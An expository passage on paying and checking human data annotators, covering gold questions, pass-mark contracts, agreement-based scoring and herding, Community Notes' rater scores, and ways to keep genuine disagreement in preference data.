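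Suppose a platform scores raters on speed and on whether their written reasons cite a guideline, but the value of the data depends mainly on whether they look up doubtful facts. A stricter score would lead raters to work faster and cite guidelines more often, but check fewer facts. Making the score more precise wouldn't help, because it would still leave out fact-checking.

Fixed pay for each task does not by itself make α zero. The rater in the running example gets $2.50 for every answer but still loses $8.70 for a mismatch, because the score affects access to future work. A requester following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice would also have to make that access depend less on the score.

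Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion depends on people doing some decent work without a reward. They assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only beyond it. That is probably true of many annotators, but not of the contractor who told Cox about choosing responses at random. If enough annotators did the same, a requester who stopped scoring would get random answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predict that employers will rely more on performance pay for people who work from home, as many annotators do.

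They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. This suits annotation rather well. A requester could score some people strictly on checking dates and doses, and pay others a steady rate, with light checks, for judging tone or helpfulness. A rater who did both under a single score would have a reason to neglect the judging.

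*Multitasking at work* provides field evidence for the basic effect. In an experiment at five Chinese electronics manufacturers, some workers received output bonuses on top of their usual pay. They produced more, and the defect rate rose. A factory can count its defects, but a requester that collects preferences may never find out that the raters stopped looking things up.

### Honest people and unknown rules

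All these calculations assume that annotators know what raises their score and act on it. Many people answer honestly out of habit or pride, and most respondents in the American survey found the metrics unclear. Economic research doesn't settle how much this matters. Prendergast's survey *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (1999) found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but also found that little was known about workers whose output is hard to measure, which includes most raters. Gao and colleagues cite four experiments on schemes that score people against one another. Participants reported truthfully in three of them and colluded on uninformative answers in the fourth.

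The payoff formula can show how much pay a rater loses by answering honestly. Suppose one task in five resembles the medicine example. At ten minutes a task, a rater working 29 hours a week sees about 35 such tasks. If the requester compares 10 per cent of answers with a peer's, a rater who always reports their own view loses about $6 a week out of $435. Many people would accept that loss without thinking about it. If the requester compares every answer, the loss rises to about $61 a week, or 14 per cent of the rater's pay, and fewer people would probably keep answering honestly.

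Not knowing the scoring rule also helps keep raters honest, up to a point. Suppose the rater in the medicine example knows that mismatches are penalized but not whether the requester compares answers with known answers or with those of peers. The rater gains by switching to A only if more than two-thirds sure that peers are the standard. But secrecy can backfire when raters guess wrong. A rater who wrongly believes that the company rewards agreement will herd even under a system that uses only gold questions, and one who believes that nobody checks anything has no financial reason to read carefully.

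An agreement score can do harm even when raters are unaware of it, because the requester still acts on it. Suppose two raters have never thought about the score. On difficult tasks, the first rater's honest answers match a random peer's 60 per cent of the time, and the second's match 40 per cent of the time. At 2 points per mismatch, the first has about a 45 per cent chance of still being on the platform after 100 scored tasks of this kind, and the second about 30 per cent. Over time, the requester would see agreement rise even though neither rater had changed their answers.

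## Checking annotators with known answers

Scoring raters against known answers removes their reason to match the answers they expect from other raters, but it works only while raters can't recognize the test questions (gold questions) and the requester's answers are right. Both conditions are hard to maintain. The practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) all struggled to choose between gold questions, agreement between raters and other checks. Teams that wanted to discard poor work also had to decide what score counted as poor.

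### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues argue that a gold question needs an answer beyond serious doubt and the same format as the ordinary tasks. Their model assumes that annotators behave the same way on gold questions as on everything else, and a question that lacks either property breaks that assumption. One unsuitable question they describe asks people to choose between two similar essays on the history of the bed. A careful annotator could prefer either, so a "wrong" answer is not evidence of carelessness. If a gold question has an unusual format, annotators can recognise it as a gold question.

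Liu and colleagues find suitable comparisons by running a reward model over the unlabelled data and taking the pairs where its predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the strongest predicted preferences. These questions look like the ordinary tasks because they come from the same data. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts then filter the model's selection.

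Comparisons with near-certain answers are usually easy. A rater who reads only the first two lines of each response might get them all right while guessing on the close cases, and a chatbot would probably pass too. The gold recordings in the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) had explicit, easily identified emotions. A perfect score on them rules out random clicking, but it doesn't show that the annotator can tell a tired voice from a sad one. To check harder judgements, a requester needs questions that are difficult but settled, such as one about a wrong dose that an expert has confirmed in a drug reference.

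Liu and colleagues tested whether the format of gold questions matters, using Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They asked 90 annotators to pick the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added line naming the response to select, which made the checks easy to spot. Everyone earned £1, and those who got both gold questions right earned another 50p.

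| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, annotators who got both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, annotators who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Named the response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap is about 11 percentage points for the disguised questions and 7 for the obvious ones, so the disguised questions seem better at identifying careful annotators. But the difference between those gaps is only about a third of one comparison out of seven, and each half of the experiment had only 45 people. Passing a question that names the answer can also mean giving a useless safety label. One such question told annotators to select a response explaining how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media, when the other response was plainly safer.

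The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. Liu and colleagues offered it to all 90 annotators, with no comparison group, and those who passed may have been careful anyway. The annotators also had little chance to learn what a check looks like in only nine tasks, and their future work didn't depend on the result. To test whether a bonus improves the data, a requester could offer it to a random half of the annotators and compare the two halves on ordinary tasks.

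### Saving effort for the checks

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model what happens when annotators have some idea which tasks are checks. In their scheme, a correct answer to a check earns a bonus. An annotator who thinks a task has probability ρ of being a check keeps adding effort until

ρ × (value of the bonus) × (extra accuracy from a little more effort) = (cost of that effort).

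This condition depends on how likely the annotator thinks it is that the task in front of them is a gold question, not on the requester's actual check rate. Suppose one task in ten is a gold question and the annotator recognises half of these at a glance. Of the remaining 95 tasks in every hundred, five are gold, so ρ drops from 10 per cent to about 5. Five minutes of careful reading, worth 17 cents in the earlier example, is now worth 9 cents. If the annotator recognises every gold question, ρ is zero for all other tasks and careful work on them earns nothing.

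Yin and colleagues focus mainly on annotators who review a model's suggested answers. Their checks are tasks on which the suggestion is wrong. They prefer to use real mistakes that earlier annotators caught and corrected, because mistakes invented by the requester may look artificial. They think a slightly artificial mistake will still work if checking a suggestion is hard and correcting it is easy, because the annotator has to read carefully to find it.

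The attention tests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were much easier to recognise because they used plainly irrelevant responses. Such tests may be enough to catch people who don't read at all during training, but they give others little reason to read ordinary responses more carefully.

### How many questions, and how long they last

Ten gold questions are enough to catch most guessers. With two options per question and a pass mark of 80 per cent, someone who flips a coin passes about 5 per cent of the time. Ten questions are much worse at separating good work from mediocre work. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of passing, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time still has a 38 per cent chance. With 100 questions, the first annotator's chance rises to more than 99 per cent and the second's falls to less than 2 per cent.

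*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) proposes a rule of thumb for tasks such as estimating prices. The number of control questions should be about the square root of the number of labels the worker will provide, so a worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 control questions and one who provides 900 would get 30. The rule is meant for measuring workers accurately and doesn't account for workers who change their behaviour because of the checks. Appen, an annotation company, recommends 50 to 100 test questions for each job.

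Gao and colleagues found that scoring unchecked tasks on agreement between annotators increases the number of gold questions a requester needs. They calculated how often a trusted evaluator would have to check answers for honest reporting to be the best outcome for the annotators as a group. Schemes that rewarded agreement needed more checks than schemes that paid a constant amount for unchecked work. When agreement is rewarded, annotators may all gain by settling on an answer that is easy to share, and the checks have to outweigh that gain. Even with the extra checks, the guarantee is weaker, as *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) points out, because whether honesty is an annotator's best choice now depends on what the others do.

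Gold questions also run out. At five a day, a set of 100 lasts one annotator 20 working days. After that, the requester must write new questions or repeat old ones, and a repeated question partly measures memory. An annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time has a less than 2 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 per cent on the 100 gold questions. If they remember the correct answers to half of the questions, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. The requester would see a big improvement even though the annotator's ordinary work had not improved.

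*SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, used CrowdFlower, which never gave a worker the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how many tasks each person could do. Following CrowdFlower's advice, the researchers made more gold questions from tasks on which all three annotators had agreed. This takes little extra work, but if three people make the same mistake, it becomes the official answer and later annotators lose marks for answering correctly. The Thai speech project limited each annotator to 30 tasks per project, partly because its recordings came from only 15 improvised situations, which attentive people might start to recognise. Each task had two gold recordings, so nobody heard more than 60 gold recordings in a project.

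Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that workers who pool what they see can recognise reused gold questions. In their experiment, participants spent longer on the questions that a tool flagged as likely gold but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Yin and colleagues' formula might have suggested a worse result. Participants may have kept working carefully on unflagged questions because those could still have been gold. People in an experiment may also be more conscientious than people who have done the same job for months.

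Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco (2023), in *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline*, asked 20 American crowdworkers what they thought of such a tool. Four were largely positive, nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative. Some called it cheating or worried about data quality. One had written a similar script when he started out, and other workers had thrown him out of an online community for it. Workers who liked the idea were often thinking of checks they had missed by accident, which could cost them the pay for a whole job. One said, "it would alert me to pay a little bit more attention".

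Several of the workers thought most gold questions were obvious anyway, and one enjoyed the challenge of spotting them. So at least some annotators look for checks, which none of the raters quoted in the American survey mentioned doing. The tool would probably be more attractive than the interviews suggest, because the researchers knew each worker's platform ID and paid only after the interview. Some workers may have been reluctant to admit they would use it to cut corners.

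### Showing annotators the answers

A requester can keep the results of gold questions secret or show them to annotators as they work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested the second approach for Amazon. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The quality score for each face was the overlap between the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero.

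Without gold questions, the average score was 73.7. It rose to 75.5 when about one photograph in five was a gold question. After submitting each of these, workers immediately saw the correct boxes beside their own and the number of faces they had missed. The team also tried several changes to pay and to how it divided the work, but none raised the score. Paying a small base rate plus a bonus for each correctly labelled face lowered it to 59.5, perhaps because workers didn't trust a promise of later payment.

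The quality of work declined over time when all the gold questions came at the start, but stayed steady when the checks continued. Workers may have relaxed once the checks stopped, but quality also declined in the group that never had any, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline. The team preferred to put many checks near the beginning and later use only one in every 20 tasks. Over 100 tasks, this required 11 gold questions instead of 20 and produced slightly better work.

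Telling workers they might lose future tasks worked about as well as offering them a bonus. The best result, an average of 79.3, came from a version that displayed a running score and a quality tier, paid bonuses, gave extra checks to people who had just failed one, and blocked those who kept failing. The team introduced these features together, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

The gain also doesn't show that people tried harder. The average time per photograph fell from 183 seconds without gold questions to 168 seconds in the best version. Workers may have learned what a good box looks like, which would make them both faster and more accurate. The weaker workers may also have left. Hettiachchi and colleagues noticed that many people quit after a few tasks when checks were visible, and the best version blocked some of the others. The requester gets better data either way, but if the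 gain came mostly from people leaving, it wouldn't show that feedback improves the work of those who stay.

Showing the answers also makes gold questions lose their usefulness sooner, because annotators then know for certain which questions were checks and what the correct answers were. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that workers could use software to share this information. Appen lets requesters hide the answers to individual test questions. A requester could sensibly teach annotators with one set of questions, showing the answers and the reasons for them, and score them on another set whose answers stay hidden.

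### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark gives annotators a target, and Liu and colleagues use a principal-agent model to show how they respond to it. The company first chooses a contract, and the annotator then chooses a level of effort θ. The annotator's payoff is *G*(*w*) − *E*(θ), where *G* is the benefit from the pay *w* and *E* is the burden of the effort. The company's payoff is μ(θ) − *w*, the value of the data minus the pay.

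The annotator receives a base wage, plus a bonus *W* if their score on *n* gold questions reaches the pass mark τ. The score is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the annotator's effort θ, which is the level of effort that would make their actual answers most probable. When effort is defined as the probability of being right, the score is the share of gold questions the annotator gets right. The contract has to be one the annotator will accept, and the company has to expect the annotator to choose whatever effort suits them best.

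With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the chances of passing are:

| Annotator's accuracy | 10 gold questions | 100 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
| 85% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

When an annotator's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, their chance of passing falls by about 11 percentage points on a test with ten questions, but only about 7 on one with 100. A further fall to 80 per cent lowers it by another 14 points with ten questions and 37 with 100. A longer test therefore penalises annotators near or below the pass mark more, but gives those well above it less reason to keep up their effort.

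For example, suppose the bonus is worth $100 to the annotator, and each percentage point of accuracy costs them $2 in effort. They do best at an accuracy of about 89 per cent with ten gold questions, 86 per cent with 100, and 83 per cent with 1,000. At those accuracies they pass about 90, 97 and 99 per cent of the time, so they pass more often on longer tests despite being less accurate. Luck matters less in a longer test, so the annotator needs a smaller safety margin.

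Liu and colleagues work out this margin for *n* questions. In their simplest case, each gold answer receives a numerical score that varies normally around θ with a variance of 1. The reward for a little more effort is then

*W* × √(*n*/2π) × exp(−*n*(θ − τ)²/2).

The annotator chooses the level of effort above the pass mark at which this reward equals the extra burden. Solving for θ gives a margin θ − τ of order √(log *n*/*n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The typical error in the average score is 1/√*n*, so the margin is about √(log *n*) times the typical error. With this margin, the chance of failing through bad luck is of order 1/√(*n* log *n*).

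When annotators adapt to the test, increasing the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 reduces the failure rate only about 14-fold. If they kept their accuracy fixed at some level above the pass mark, the failure rate would fall much faster, decreasing exponentially with the number of questions. For example, someone who was always 90 per cent accurate would fail 7 per cent of ten-question tests but fewer than 0.1 per cent of 100-question tests.

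These failures cost the company money because the model's annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept a bonus they might lose through bad luck. The company would earn more if it could observe effort directly, but this gap also shrinks at the rate of 1/√(*n* log *n*). Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can improve on that rate in the worst case.

A company can respond by raising the pass mark as it adds questions. In the $100 example with 1,000 questions, raising it from 80 to 86 per cent would raise the annotator's accuracy from 83 back to a little over 88 per cent. Increasing the bonus is much less efficient. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, a bonus ten times larger would raise accuracy only from 86 to 89 per cent. But a high pass mark is fair only if careful annotators can comfortably exceed it, and repeated testing will eventually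 remove some of them by chance.

A company could also pay for each correct gold answer instead of setting a pass mark. Liu and colleagues show that the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts it a hundredfold. They add that the company has less direct control over workers' effort, because it no longer sets a standard to reach. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes another scheme, in which workers may skip questions. Every correct answer to a control question multiplies their pay, and every skipped one reduces it. This gives workers a reason to skip questions they can't answer instead of guessing.

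A company can adjust payments like these more easily than access to work, which an annotator either has or loses. According to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people who fail the entry quiz, made up entirely of test questions, aren't paid for it and can never work on that job. For someone who depends on the platform, passing may be worth far more than any bonus, so they may keep their score well above the pass mark, especially if the company doesn't tell them what it is.

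### When the known answer is wrong

A gold answer is the requester's answer. Appen's *Quality Management* describes a system that compares each contributor's answer with the job owner's. The job owner's answer hardly differs from the correct one when contributors label a photograph of a bicycle, but it may be only a preference when they compare a blunt answer with a polite one.

An annotator might face ten gold questions with a pass mark of 80 per cent and think the official answers to two of them are wrong. On each of the other eight, they have, say, a 95 per cent chance of being right. If they answer honestly, they must get all eight right to pass, and their chance of doing so is 66 per cent. If they give the requester's answers to the two disputed questions, their chance of passing rises to 99 per cent. An annotator who learns what the requester thinks therefore has a strong reason to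 adopt it.

Feedback on questions with known answers can teach annotators the requester's taste. After losing marks twice for preferring a direct answer to a cautious one, an annotator may start choosing the cautious answer on ordinary tasks too. If other annotators see the same corrections and do the same, the requester's taste will appear in the data as if several people had independently agreed with it. This resembles Prendergast's yes-men, except that the supervisor has written down the expected opinion in advance. The corrections are useful when the task is to apply the requester's guidelines, because they teach annotators the job, but they bias the data when the purpose is to find out what people prefer.

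*SemStyle* revised or removed gold questions that workers consistently got wrong, and some workers successfully challenged the official answers. Appen tells requesters to review responses to their test questions and update the questions when necessary. Visible gold helps requesters find faulty questions because annotators can see the official answers and dispute them. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend letting workers flag faulty questions, though they assumed in their own study that every photograph had a single correct set of boxes.

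When most annotators get a gold question wrong, an expert should review it before the requester decides whether to delete it, preferably with the written reasons of those who disagreed with the expected answer. The requester should leave the question out of everyone's score in the meantime. A question that most people fail can still be a good one. In the earlier medicine example, 60 per cent of raters were expected to miss an incorrect dose in a fluent response. A gold question based on that comparison would look faulty if judged only by its failure rate, but it would identify the raters who check doses.

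## Scoring annotators by agreement with one another

A requester who buys several answers to each task can compare annotators with one another instead of writing gold questions. This costs nothing extra, but it again gives annotators an incentive to guess how others will answer.

### Computing the score

In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of scoring Mechanical Turk workers who had labelled replies from political forums as sarcastic or not. The simplest score was the percentage of replies on which an annotator agreed with the majority. This gives too much credit to people who always pick a common answer. If two annotators each label 90 per cent of replies "not sarcastic" without reading them, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance.

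Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two annotators agreed on 85 per cent of replies, their kappa would be only 0.17. Swanson and colleagues calculated each annotator's kappa with every other annotator who had labelled at least ten of the same replies, then multiplied the annotator's vote by the average of those kappas.

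They point out that a score like this depends on whom the annotator is compared with. Suppose an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions shares tasks with two equally good colleagues and three people who answer by flipping a coin. That annotator's average agreement with the other five is 63 per cent. An annotator who is right only 75 per cent of the time, but whose five colleagues are all right 90 per cent of the time, scores 70 per cent. On the sarcasm labels, none of the more elaborate methods, including Dawid and Skene's, clearly improved on a plain majority vote.

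### When matching others means being right

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) gives a condition under which paying for agreement is safe. Suppose an annotator earns a bonus whenever their answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's. Honesty pays best if, after doing the task, the annotator thinks their own answer is also the one a colleague is most likely to give, and if the bonus multiplied by their margin of confidence covers the cost of the effort. With a ten-cent bonus and a 70–30 belief about the colleague's answer, the margin is worth four cents, or about ten seconds of work at $15 an hour.

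Many ordinary labelling tasks meet the condition, but it tends to fail when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 5 per cent of photographs contain a cat. Careful annotators spot 60 per cent of the cats and wrongly report one in 2 per cent of the other photographs. An annotator who thinks they see a cat has a 61 per cent chance of being right. But the chance that a colleague will also report a cat is only about 38 per cent, so the annotator is more likely to match by answering "no cat".

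The ESP game, an early online game, rewarded two people for giving an image the same label, so players could do well by entering very common words. Its designers responded by making common labels "taboo words" that earned no points.

### Five raters, three of them the same

Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 84 per cent of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

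If two of the five start copying a third, those three always form a majority, so the majority is right only as often as the person being copied. Three of the ten pairs now always agree, while the other seven still agree 58 per cent of the time, so average agreement rises to 71 per cent.

| | All five independent | Two copy a third |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 84% | 70% |
| Average agreement between pairs | 58% | 71% |
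| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 70% |
| How often each of the three matches the majority | 75% | 100% |
| How often each of the other two matches the majority | 75% | 58% |

A requester who removed everyone below 70 per cent agreement with the majority would keep all five raters in the first case. In the second, the same requester would dismiss the only two people still working independently of the others. Individual scores on gold questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rater is still right 70 per cent of the time.

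Weighting votes by kappa increases the effect of copying on the result. If yes and no are equally common and only one of five raters copies another, the two matching raters have an average kappa of 0.37 each, and the other three have 0.16 each. The pair's combined weight is 0.74 against 0.48, so they outvote the other three on every question. Accuracy falls to 70 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if the requester had counted all votes equally.

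This can happen without raters meeting or exchanging answers, as long as several of them can follow the same easy rule, such as "pick the longer response". Suppose the rule is right 70 per cent of the time, as careful readers are, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If everyone else reads carefully, a rater who follows the rule matches a colleague 58 per cent of the time, as often as one who reads. If everyone else follows the rule, following it guarantees a match, while reading still gives only 58 per cent. An agreement score therefore gives these raters no incentive to read on their own, whatever their colleagues do.

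### A weight that follows the consensus

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, describes a production system that handles tens of millions of receipt lines a day for price statistics. Annotators decide whether a product name belongs in a proposed category, for example whether icing sugar counts as granulated sugar. Each annotator *a* votes *v*ₐ = +1 for yes or −1 for no, and has a reliability weight *r*ₐ. The system adds up the weighted votes,

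*O* = Σ *r*ₐ*v*ₐ,

and accepts the name if *O* is positive or rejects it if *O* is negative. Ties go to a human adjudicator.

Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the system adds 0.1 to the weight of everyone who voted with the weighted consensus and subtracts 0.1 from the weight of everyone who voted against it. Weights stay between 0 and 2. The current weights therefore affect the consensus used to update them.

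Beskorovainyi tested the rule in a simulation with 1,500 items and 12 annotators. Five were experts (right 85 to 97 per cent of the time), five were mediocre (58 to 72 per cent) and two were adversarial (35 to 50 per cent). Each item received three, five or seven votes. With three votes, the weighted rule recovered the true labels no better than a plain majority. It beat the plain majority by less than a percentage point with five votes and by about two points with seven. Dawid and Skene's method beat it by six to seven points.

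The weights had little effect because almost all of them reached the cap. An annotator who agrees with the consensus 90 per cent of the time gains 0.08 per item on average and approaches the cap after about 13 items. One who agrees 60 per cent of the time gains 0.02 per item and approaches it after about 50, and from then on the two have almost the same weight. In the simulation, the median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre annotators.

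With three votes per item, even the adversarial annotators ended with a median weight of 1.9, partly because each annotator's own vote counts towards the consensus. Suppose an annotator who is right 40 per cent of the time votes alongside two colleagues who are each right 75 per cent of the time. The annotator is outvoted only when both colleagues vote the other way, so they match the consensus about 64 per cent of the time and their weight rises. If the system compared them only with the two colleagues, and only when those two agreed, they would match 42 per cent of the time and their weight would fall.

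Beskorovainyi calls this a negative result and defends the rule only as a way to give each annotator a simple, auditable number. The simulated annotators voted independently, without trying to predict the consensus. If they all followed the same easy signal, and it was right 70 per cent of the time, they would all reach the cap after ten items, with perfect agreement but 70 per cent accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method would handle shared mistakes no better.

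The rule gives annotators only a weak reason to follow the consensus, though. An annotator whose weight is at the cap gains nothing by agreeing, and a single disagreement lowers their weight by 0.1, which they recover with their next agreement. The incentive would be stronger if the weight also decided who got work. Specialists who receive mainly difficult items would then be most at risk. If a specialist correctly disagreed with the consensus on 60 per cent of their items, their weight would fall from 1 to 0 in about 50 items.

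The production system also lets its own classifier vote once the classifier passes a quality check. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors, and suggests two safeguards that have not yet been tested: capping the weight of its vote and sending a fixed share of items only to humans.

### Experiments that paid for agreement

Experiments on paying people to agree have had more favourable results than these calculations suggest. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared several financial and social incentives for workers classifying a website's content. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The two most effective incentives were a penalty for disagreement and the Bayesian truth serum, which also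 asks people to predict what others will answer.

Faltings and colleagues describe another experiment, in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a randomly chosen worker's answer raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer did.

Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose*, made the same comparison on a harder task. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw five photographs taken inside a building and marked on a floor plan where the photographer had stood. The researchers told half the workers that their pay depended on being close to the true location, and told the others that it depended on being close to where most workers put their pins. After the researchers removed people who had plainly made no effort, 41 workers remained in the first group and 43 in the second. The group paid for matching the majority gave answers that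 were more accurate and closer together.

The payoff calculation in the medicine example doesn't predict this, because a worker who expects others to find the right spot should, at best, do equally well under both schemes. Rao and colleagues suggest that paying for the majority answer may have discouraged careless workers, or made people think harder about which clues others would notice. The researchers removed 18 per cent of one group and 19 per cent of the other, so the most obvious carelessness was about equally common in both. Careless people may still have left before finishing, and the experiment can't show how many.

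The hardest photograph gave a different result. It contained none of the landmarks marked on the floor plan, and many workers mistook a sign pointing towards an exit for the exit itself. The wrong location they chose was the most popular answer in both groups, but a larger share of the workers paid for matching the majority chose it. Some of them may have expected others to go by the sign. This is herding among people who couldn't see one another's answers, though the evidence comes from only one photograph.

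Faltings and colleagues argue that the earlier successes of paying workers for agreement came from tasks where the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to fall back on. Preference data often has one, such as the longer or more polite response. The workers in Rao and colleagues' experiment also did only five tasks for 15 cents and had little chance to learn what the majority usually chose, whereas someone who rates chatbots every day for six months has much more.

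### Seeing what others answered

An annotator who can see other people's answers doesn't have to guess them. To test how much such information changes answers, Faltings and colleagues asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. The average answer was off by about 1.1 without a hint, and by about 5.6 when the instructions said that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image.

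Answers moved towards 60 without bunching at 60, so most workers evidently didn't just copy the number. They probably counted, but let the number influence what they thought they saw or when they stopped. This is closer to anchoring than to deliberate herding, and a better scoring rule might not prevent it entirely. Adding more workers wouldn't help either, because the hint pushed them all in the same direction.

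When the instructions included the correct average as a hint, the mean answer was off by about 2.9, which was worse than with no hint. That difference may be partly chance, but it gives requesters no reason to show annotators even an accurate average before they answer.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

The best evidence from a large working system comes from volunteers rather than paid annotators. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, Community Notes lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. New contributors can rate notes but need a Rating Impact of at least 5 before they can write them, according to Social Media Today. This score rises when they rate a note before it has a status and their rating matches its eventual status, and falls when their rating is the opposite.

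The result is not a simple majority vote. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the model behind it:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform estimates the terms on the right from all the ratings together. If only one political side likes a note, the model attributes most of that support to the shared viewpoint and little to the note's helpfulness. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness reaches 0.4. Raters therefore have to anticipate what people on both sides will accept, which should make it harder for one faction to set the standard.

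The platform also publishes rules to stop people from improving their scores by rating a note after they know the outcome. In the version set out in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rating counts towards the rater's score only if they made it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because the platform releases all ratings after that. They must also have rated the note before it first received a status of helpful or not helpful. If the status later flips between the two, ratings made before the flip also count, so copying the first status hurts the rater's score. Late ratings still help decide the note's status but can't improve the rater's score.

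The score is (*s* − 10*h*)/*t*, where *t* is the number of eligible ratings, *s* is how many of them matched the final status, and *h* is the number of extremely abusive notes the rater called helpful. A rater below 0.66 drops out of the second round of calculations, which gives more influence to people with good records. Someone with 36 matches in 40 eligible ratings scores 0.9, but calling one extremely abusive note helpful lowers the score to 0.65.

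These rules prevent raters from copying one another, but raters can still predict how others will judge a note. A rating on a note that never gets a clear status has no effect on a rater's score, so the safest way to build a good record is to rate notes that nearly everyone will judge alike. Other requirements described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), such as a verified phone number and six months of activity on X, make it harder for one person to use several accounts to agree with their own ratings.

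Alimohammadi and colleagues estimate that after the Rating Impact rule was introduced in September 2022, the share of raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. In a fixed group of 1,202 users, the correlation between users' ratings and how well their viewpoints matched those of the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

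Alimohammadi and colleagues read this as evidence of strategic conformity, but acknowledge that the data are observational. The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Twitter also began showing notes to all its US users in October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company later that month. Any of these could have changed who rated notes and how. New arrivals cannot have directly caused the weaker correlation in the fixed group, but the correlation would also have weakened if people had begun judging notes more fairly and less by their politics, as the platform wanted. The move away from controversial notes is harder to explain as an improvement.

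In an announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the company said that making new contributors earn the right to write notes had raised average note quality so much that it would apply the rule to everyone. Quality may well have improved, since people who have rated notes for a while probably learn what a good one looks like. But if the company judged quality by contributors' ratings, notes written to please those contributors would also count as better.

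Alimohammadi and colleagues' model shows why conformity is hard to correct later. Each rater balances their own judgement against the result they expect and submits

report = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus,

where ρ is the weight they give to their own view. Suppose raters think on average that a note deserves 0.2 but expect a consensus of 0.8. With ρ at 0.6, their average report is 0.44. Ten thousand more raters with the same expectation would make the average more precise, but it would still be 0.44.

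### Keeping disagreement in the data

In paid annotation, the requester controls what annotators see, so it is easier than on a public platform to hide their answers from one another until everyone has submitted. The requester should also keep averages, earlier ratings and other hints out of the instructions.

If annotators need to discuss a task, the requester can collect each person's judgement beforehand and keep it with the final one. In a consensus meeting between two raters, this would show who changed their answer. If the same person gives way nine times out of ten, an expert can review some of those tasks to see whether that person was usually wrong or just easier to overrule. The requester shouldn't score the first judgements by how well they match the final ones, because raters would then start guessing their partner's answer before the meeting.

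Collecting more answers can also hide disagreement. Cook and colleagues describe software that can keep sending disputed items to new annotators until agreement reaches the level the requester wants. This makes sense if the first annotators made mistakes. But suppose people genuinely differ, with 60 per cent preferring response A and 40 per cent preferring B, and the requester keeps asking until one response leads by two votes. B will win about 31 per cent of the time. If the requester then stores only the winner, the record won't show that opinion was divided. The software does link each answer to the person who gave it, so a requester can preserve the split.

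One forum reply in Swanson and colleagues' data read, "And this is a bad thing?" None of the first six annotators called it sarcastic, but 52 per cent did when the researchers collected 25 labels. An agreement score based on the first six would have penalized anyone who heard sarcasm in it. Storing the share of votes for each answer, instead of a single label, lets a model learn that the reply is ambiguous. Requesters should not cancel tasks for people who seem likely to disagree, because their disagreement can show that an item is ambiguous.

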